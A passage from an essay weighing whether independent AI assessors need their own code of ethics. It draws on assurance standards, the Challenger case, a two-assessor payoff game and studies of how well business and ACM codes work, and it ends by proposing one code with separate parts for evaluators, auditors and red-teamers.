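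But a contract can't settle whether an assessor should sign it, or whether the assessor should carry on when the developer shortens the schedule, as SecureBio had to decide. Contracts also reflect the developer's bargaining power, and the people who will rely on the report don't take part in the negotiations.

Ordinary morality may not fill these gaps. People know without a code that lying is wrong, but ordinary morality also lets them favour those close to them. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) gives the example of a parent who drives a child to school instead of sending them by bus. The extra car slightly raises the risk of a fatal accident, but nobody blames the parent. An assessor might similarly think it fair to give her colleagues' salaries a little weight when she words a borderline finding. Her readers rely on her to ignore those salaries, so her role demands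 more than ordinary decency does.

The premise is sound. Several organisations faced the same problems in 2026, including short deadlines, redactions, narrow scope and tests that reached uninvolved people. The worst problem, a serious danger that an assessor has promised to keep secret, has no public example yet, so any rule for it will be partly guesswork. But an assessor who faced it might have only days to decide what to do.

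### Whether assurance standards already suffice

Shea Brown of BABL AI makes the best case against writing new rules. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), he argues that the assurance profession worked out decades ago how to structure independence and make a report credible. Its international standard, ISAE 3000, covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information. He thinks AI lacks suitable criteria for judging systems, but that rebuilding the rest of the framework from scratch risks producing something weaker.

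ISAE 3000 distinguishes five parties:

- the responsible party, which owns whatever the assurance concerns
- the measurer or evaluator, who measures it against criteria
- the engaging party, which commissions the work
- the practitioner, who gives an independent conclusion
- the intended users, who rely on the report

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. When METR examined Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research, Anthropic was the responsible party and had also made the original judgement, while METR did work similar to a practitioner's. The scheme also separates clients from beneficiaries, as a code for AI assessors would have to.

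The standard offers two levels of assurance. The practitioner gives a positive opinion under reasonable assurance, but under limited assurance says only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. An assessor with two weeks and restricted access could rarely justify more than limited assurance.

Brown's main evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accounting firms coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform followed its own policies, but the field struggled to judge how the platforms' algorithms actually behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

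Brown has an interest in this conclusion because his firm sells audits, certifies auditors and was among those that urged the Commission to take this approach. But his account of the audits includes a failure that reflects badly on his own trade, and his argument deserves an answer on its merits.

The first difficulty is that ISAE 3000 covers only part of the work. Brown himself separates assurance, in which a practitioner gives an opinion, from testing, which produces the evidence for that opinion. Red-teamers who look for ways around a model's safeguards give no such opinion, and neither do evaluators who only report a score. Yet testing can itself cause harm, as Irregular's tests did to third parties before anyone had written a conclusion.

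The gaps he identifies in the standard are also all technical. They concern criteria, the treatment of systems whose answers vary from run to run, and practitioners' skills. An assessor with better criteria for a model's behaviour would still need guidance on whom to warn about a danger, and on how to resist a developer that might withhold the next model.

Brown could fairly reply that ISAE 3000 was never meant to contain those rules. It requires practitioners to follow the international accountants' code or rules at least as demanding, so assessors could add the missing duties to the code they follow. He already supports the code of conduct that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing. Brown objects to reinventing assurance, not to a code for people who audit AI, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

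His reply also exposes a weakness in the premise. The codes of accountants, engineers, security testers and inspectors each leave important gaps, but any of them could contain any rule if amended enough, so "even amended" is true only if it means a few small changes. It matters more who would make the amendments and whom they would bind. A board of accountants can rewrite its own code, but the code would not bind METR's researchers, who do not belong to an accountancy body.

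Even this obstacle could be overcome. In January 2025 the board that writes the international accountants' code published ethics standards for assurance on companies' sustainability reports that are also written for practitioners outside accountancy, and it could do the same for AI. The premise therefore holds for evaluators and red-teamers, whose work no assurance code describes. For auditors, an accountants' code with a substantial AI section might be enough.

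### How a code could help an assessor refuse

Writing a rule down doesn't make anyone follow it. The philosopher Michael Davis has the best account of how a code might still change behaviour.

Luegenbiehl and Davis illustrate it with the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously advised against it because they feared the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. The space centre wanted to go ahead but needed the company's approval. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, at first refused to give it. Then his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he changed his mind. A seal failed the next morning, and the explosion killed all seven people on board.

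An engineer who objects to a job only as a private person risks losing it to someone with fewer scruples. The employer can treat her qualms as a personal defect. But if all engineers put safety first, the employer gains nothing by replacing her, because the next engineer will object too. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore describe a code as a "contract between professionals", which protects each of them from competitors who would take advantage of their good conduct.

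They consider two other explanations of why professions have codes. One is that new professions imitate law and medicine, but this doesn't explain why engineers argued for decades about what their codes should contain. The other is that a profession needs a code to get high pay and prestige, but this doesn't explain why early codes had so many rules about how engineers should treat each other, some of which the public might have disliked.

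The duty to follow the code also doesn't depend on a promise. Even if Lund had never joined an engineering society, he benefited as a working engineer from the trust that other engineers had earned, so fairness required him to do his part. By the same reasoning, a consultancy that calls itself an independent evaluator benefits from the refusals of stricter organisations, so it owes them similar conduct whether or not it signs anything.

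The theory depends on engineers generally following the code. If they did not, Luegenbiehl and Davis say, it would be "a dead letter" and Lund would have no professional reason to obey it. This creates a dilemma for AI assessors. Writing down a rule they already follow, such as refusing pay that depends on the findings, changes little, but a rule few of them follow does not yet protect anyone who obeys it. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when enough organisations have signed, so that none has to go first.

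### A game with two assessors

An invented example shows what such a pledge can achieve. A developer needs an outside report and offers the work to two assessors, A and B, on condition that it can edit their conclusions. If one assessor accepts, the job is worth $400,000 to that assessor. If both accept, they split that amount equally. If both refuse, the developer drops the condition, and they share $600,000 instead, because the work is worth more when readers trust the report more.

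| What the assessors do | A's gain without a code | A's gain if breaking the code costs $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse the bad terms | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| A refuses, B accepts | $0 | $0 |
| A accepts, B refuses | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Both accept | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Without a code, A earns more by accepting whether B refuses ($400,000 instead of $300,000) or accepts ($200,000 instead of nothing). B faces the same choices, so both accept and earn $200,000 each, although both would prefer to refuse together and earn $300,000 each. This can happen even if both are honest.

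Suppose they both sign a code that forbids the developer's terms, and that breaking it costs $150,000 in lost reputation and other work. If A expects B to refuse, A now does better by refusing too, because refusing is worth $300,000 and accepting is worth $250,000. If A expects B to accept, A still does better by accepting, which is worth $50,000, while refusing is worth nothing. If B refuses with probability *q*, A expects $300,000 × *q* from refusing and $250,000 × *q* + $50,000 × (1 − *q*) from accepting, so refusing is better when *q* is above one half.

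For the code to work, therefore, an assessor must lose something by breaking it, and each assessor must believe that the other will probably keep to it. Davis's account explains this belief more fully than it explains the loss. Without that loss, A would accept even if it were certain that B would refuse.

If B never signs the code, it faces no penalty for breaking it, so B accepts the bad terms whatever A does. A would earn nothing by refusing and $50,000 by accepting, so A also accepts and breaks the code. A penalty above $200,000 would make A refuse, but the developer would then give B the whole job. The code would have made A poorer without improving the report.

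Large consultancies could put the small non-profits in A's position by staying outside a code, as McKinsey stayed outside the British consultants' bodies. The signatories have some protection if a developer needs skills that only they have. Otherwise, regulators, insurers and large customers would have to protect them by rejecting reports written on bad terms. B's report would then be of little use to the developer, which would have a reason to offer A better terms.

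The assessors might refuse bad terms without a code if they expected to meet repeatedly, because whoever accepted bad terms once could expect the other to accept them from then on. With the payoffs in the table and no penalty, this threat is enough to deter them if each future job is worth at least half as much to them as the one before it. But each assessor has to know what the other accepted, and these contracts are usually confidential. A code could help by defining unacceptable terms and requiring members to publish the terms they agree to.

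### Evidence on whether codes change conduct

No one has tested a code on AI assessors. The largest body of research concerns companies' own codes, which are closer to house policies. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), reviewed 79 empirical studies with very mixed results:

| Finding | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The code was effective | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
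| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| The code might do harm | One study |

These figures count studies regardless of size or rigor, so they do not mean that a code has a 35% chance of working. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions, such as whether colleagues behaved ethically. People at a company with a code may give more favorable answers because the company already cared about ethics when it wrote the code.

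Only five of the studies used laboratory experiments, which can separate these explanations. In one, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated company. Students who had received a letter from its president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical decisions than those whose letter did not mention ethics. But a letter from a company's president differs from a code that competitors have agreed on.

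*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) later found that the existence of a code alone explained very little of the unethical behaviour observed. A model explained 32% when it also included the code's content, how often and how well the organisation communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of their work. Some codes were counterproductive. These results give assessors little reason to expect much from a code that is simply posted on a website, though they do not prove that better communication causes better behaviour.

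A more relevant experiment tested the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All participants imagined they had just become the lead developer at a fictional company.

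The researchers showed 29 students and 49 professionals, chosen at random, a short version of the ACM code with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards. Each participant then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based on real dilemmas.

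The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations. In one, the developer could either copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code (10%) would have copied the data, compared with six of the 56 who did not see it (11%).

The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects. By a rough calculation, with about 50 professionals in each group, it would have missed a difference of 20 percentage points about half the time. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, and the experiment measured only what people said they intended to do.

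The experiment also did not test Davis's mechanism. Participants decided alone, with no client threatening to replace them and no competitor whose behaviour they had to predict. The result counts against the idea that people act better after reading a code, but leaves open whether a code helps someone who already knows what is right but fears losing the work.

In an incidental finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests was willing to write software that evades a test. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing (p = .013). The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that worked cases could teach more than general principles. The National Society of Professional Engineers has long published its ethics board's answers to members' questions, and AI assessors could do the same with cases such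 as Irregular's.

There is no direct evidence that a code would change what AI assessors do. A code could plausibly help them refuse bad terms if most of their competitors also sign it and readers care whether an assessor has signed. Without those conditions, the premise is probably false.

### Whether the benefits exceed the costs now

The most likely benefits of a separate code are that assessors would find it easier to refuse bad terms and lawmakers would have conduct rules to cite. A separate code would also have several drawbacks.

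#### Premature rules

Methods for testing AI change within months, and early rules may preserve bad practices. American electrical engineers voted for a code in 1906 and adopted it in 1912. The code made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation and limited duties to the public largely to educating people and avoiding misleading statements. Critics attacked it almost immediately. A hurried code for AI assessors might similarly treat today's restrictive contracts as normal.

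The best answer is to separate rules about conduct from rules about method. Assessors can disclose who paid them before there is a better way to measure deception. The drafters could leave sampling and scoring to technical standards, and put an expiry date on the rules they are least sure of, such as those on reporting grave dangers. If they wait, others may write the rules. According to Brown, the British government announced a consortium in September 2025 to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession, including a code of ethics.

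#### Small and adversarial researchers

Unlike a large firm, a team of three cannot afford a compliance officer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that requirements should depend on an assessor's size, so a small one might need only detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest. They also cite a warning that assessors and developers' employees could form an ideological "monoculture" if they have similar ideas about risk. A code that only established groups can follow would make that more likely.

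Strict rules on independence could also exclude people in poorer countries. Adan and colleagues describe a joint testing exercise in 2025, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. A code that reserved the title of assessor for organisations that control their own infrastructure would exclude researchers who may be the only ones able to spot a failure in Kiswahili. These researchers should instead disclose what they controlled and what others did for them.

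Some researchers attack public AI models without the developer's permission, and they often find problems that invited assessors miss. If a code requires written permission, a developer could quote it to portray these researchers as unethical. A code can avoid this by applying only to assessors who work by agreement with a developer, and by stating that uninvited testing is not in itself misconduct.

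#### A substitute for law

Developers might use a code to fend off regulation, as consultants may have done with theirs. Kaptein and Schwartz found that scholars list looser regulation among the advantages of company codes.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation safety and financial reporting. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI arguably has all of these features. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private assessors, under public oversight, could handle governance audits and tests that only query the model.

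The study describes what governments do but does not directly measure which arrangements work best. Public bodies are also slow to hire. But the recommendation is sensible, because no code can require a developer to give outside assessors access. A public body will also need conduct rules for the assessors it hires, so a code and a law can support each other.

#### Rules drafted by those they bind

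Davis's theory strengthens this objection, because it treats a code as an agreement among professionals, and the public is not a party to that agreement. Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that engineers are members of the public too, so a rational engineer wants every other engineer to put safety first. A similar argument applies to AI assessors, who also have to live in a world with the models they test.

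This works well for catastrophic risks, which assessors share with everyone else, but less well for narrower questions. An assessor may lose little if the code permits vague redaction notices, while a hospital that buys the model loses a lot. People who rely on assessments should therefore have a veto over the rules on fees, disclosure and redaction.

Competition law is another reason to involve outsiders. Agreements between competitors to refuse work can be illegal even when their purpose is respectable. The engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978. A duty to disclose a developer's editing rights is fairly safe legally, but a common minimum fee would be risky. The joint refusal in the two-assessor game falls between them, so the drafters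 would need legal advice before including it.

A short code that covers only conduct, has an expiry date and gives outsiders a veto probably has more benefits than drawbacks, even now. This judgment does not extend to a long code that settles testing methods or restricts who may do the work.

### Three middle courses

Even if every premise were true, a standalone code might not be the best choice, because something less ambitious could achieve the same goals with less effort.

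#### An AI supplement to an existing code

Assessors could take the accountants' code and add a few pages on dangerous tests, access to models and warnings to the public. This is the quickest way to get well-tested rules on conflicts of interest, and it comes closest to what Brown wants. Accountancy bodies could discipline their own members under this code from the first day.

But most specialist assessors are not members. They could adopt the text voluntarily, but they would have no say when the accountants revised it. A supplement would also have to override parts of the original, such as the limits on disclosing confidential information, and readers might not know which rule applied.

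#### One code with separate parts

A common part of the code would cover honesty, conflicts of interest, confidentiality and harm to outsiders. Evaluators would have extra rules on reporting uncertainty, auditors on criteria and conclusions, and red-teamers on permission and containment. This structure suits an organisation like METR, which does all three kinds of work.

Engineers tried something similar in 1947, when all eight major American engineering organisations adopted or assented to a single code. Some also kept their own codes and gradually relied on them more, and the joint code lost influence. A later revision therefore divided it into fundamental principles, canons and detailed guidelines, so that a society could adopt the principles without the guidelines. Most major societies then adopted the general parts, at least to some extent.

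Byrne (2000), in a review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, thought judging engineering largely by its codes leads, perhaps inevitably, to conflicting results. The early codes did conflict. For example, civil engineers could accept payment only from the client, while electrical engineers could also take a supplier's money if the client agreed. AI assessors have fewer organisations to reconcile, and would do well to agree on the common part before each group becomes attached to its own version.

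The common part should be short enough to remember, but a short text leaves many questions unanswered. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether Lund's duty to protect "the public" included the seven astronauts, who worked for the client. The codes they examined did not settle this. An AI assessor could face the same doubt about a danger that threatens only the developer's staff, so the code should state that "the public" includes them.

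Dividing the code into parts could also create loopholes. An assessor might call her work an evaluation to escape the rules for auditors, even though the developer advertises it as proof of safety. The code should therefore apply the auditors' part to any work that the assessor lets the developer present as an independent judgement.

#### Contract terms for every developer

Developers could instead be required to accept the same minimum terms from every assessor. These terms might limit redactions to listed grounds, protect reports to an authority about serious danger, and require notice before access ends. If no developer could offer worse terms, B could not undercut A in the two-assessor game, whether or not B had signed a code. Contract terms are therefore the most effective of the three against pressure from developers.

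Someone has to make the developers agree to the terms, though. The International Accord is a partial precedent. Clothing brands that signed it pay sliding-scale fees for a shared factory safety programme. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Accord depends on companies choosing to join. A law could make the terms compulsory, and so could a large government customer that buys only from developers who accept them.

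Contract terms also do little to prevent faults by the assessors themselves, such as hiding a donor's shares, running a badly isolated hacking test or exaggerating a result. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and they may choose not to if a misleading report suits them both.

| | AI supplement | One code with separate parts | Compulsory contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Members of the existing profession and volunteers | Assessors who sign | Developers, and assessors who work for them |
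| **Main advantage** | Tested rules and existing discipline | Covers all three kinds of work | No assessor can win work by accepting worse terms |
| **Main weakness** | Specialists do not control it | Outsiders can undercut it | Needs a law or powerful customers; misses assessors' own conflicts |

One code with separate parts is the best choice for assessors' own conduct, and it can take much of its text on conflicts of interest from accountants' codes. It would still be a standalone code, but writing it is a much smaller project than creating a new profession with its own exams and licences. Assessors could attach the contract terms to the code as a model agreement and publish any departure from it in each report. Regulators and customers could then see which developers insist on worse terms and decide whether to accept reports written under them.
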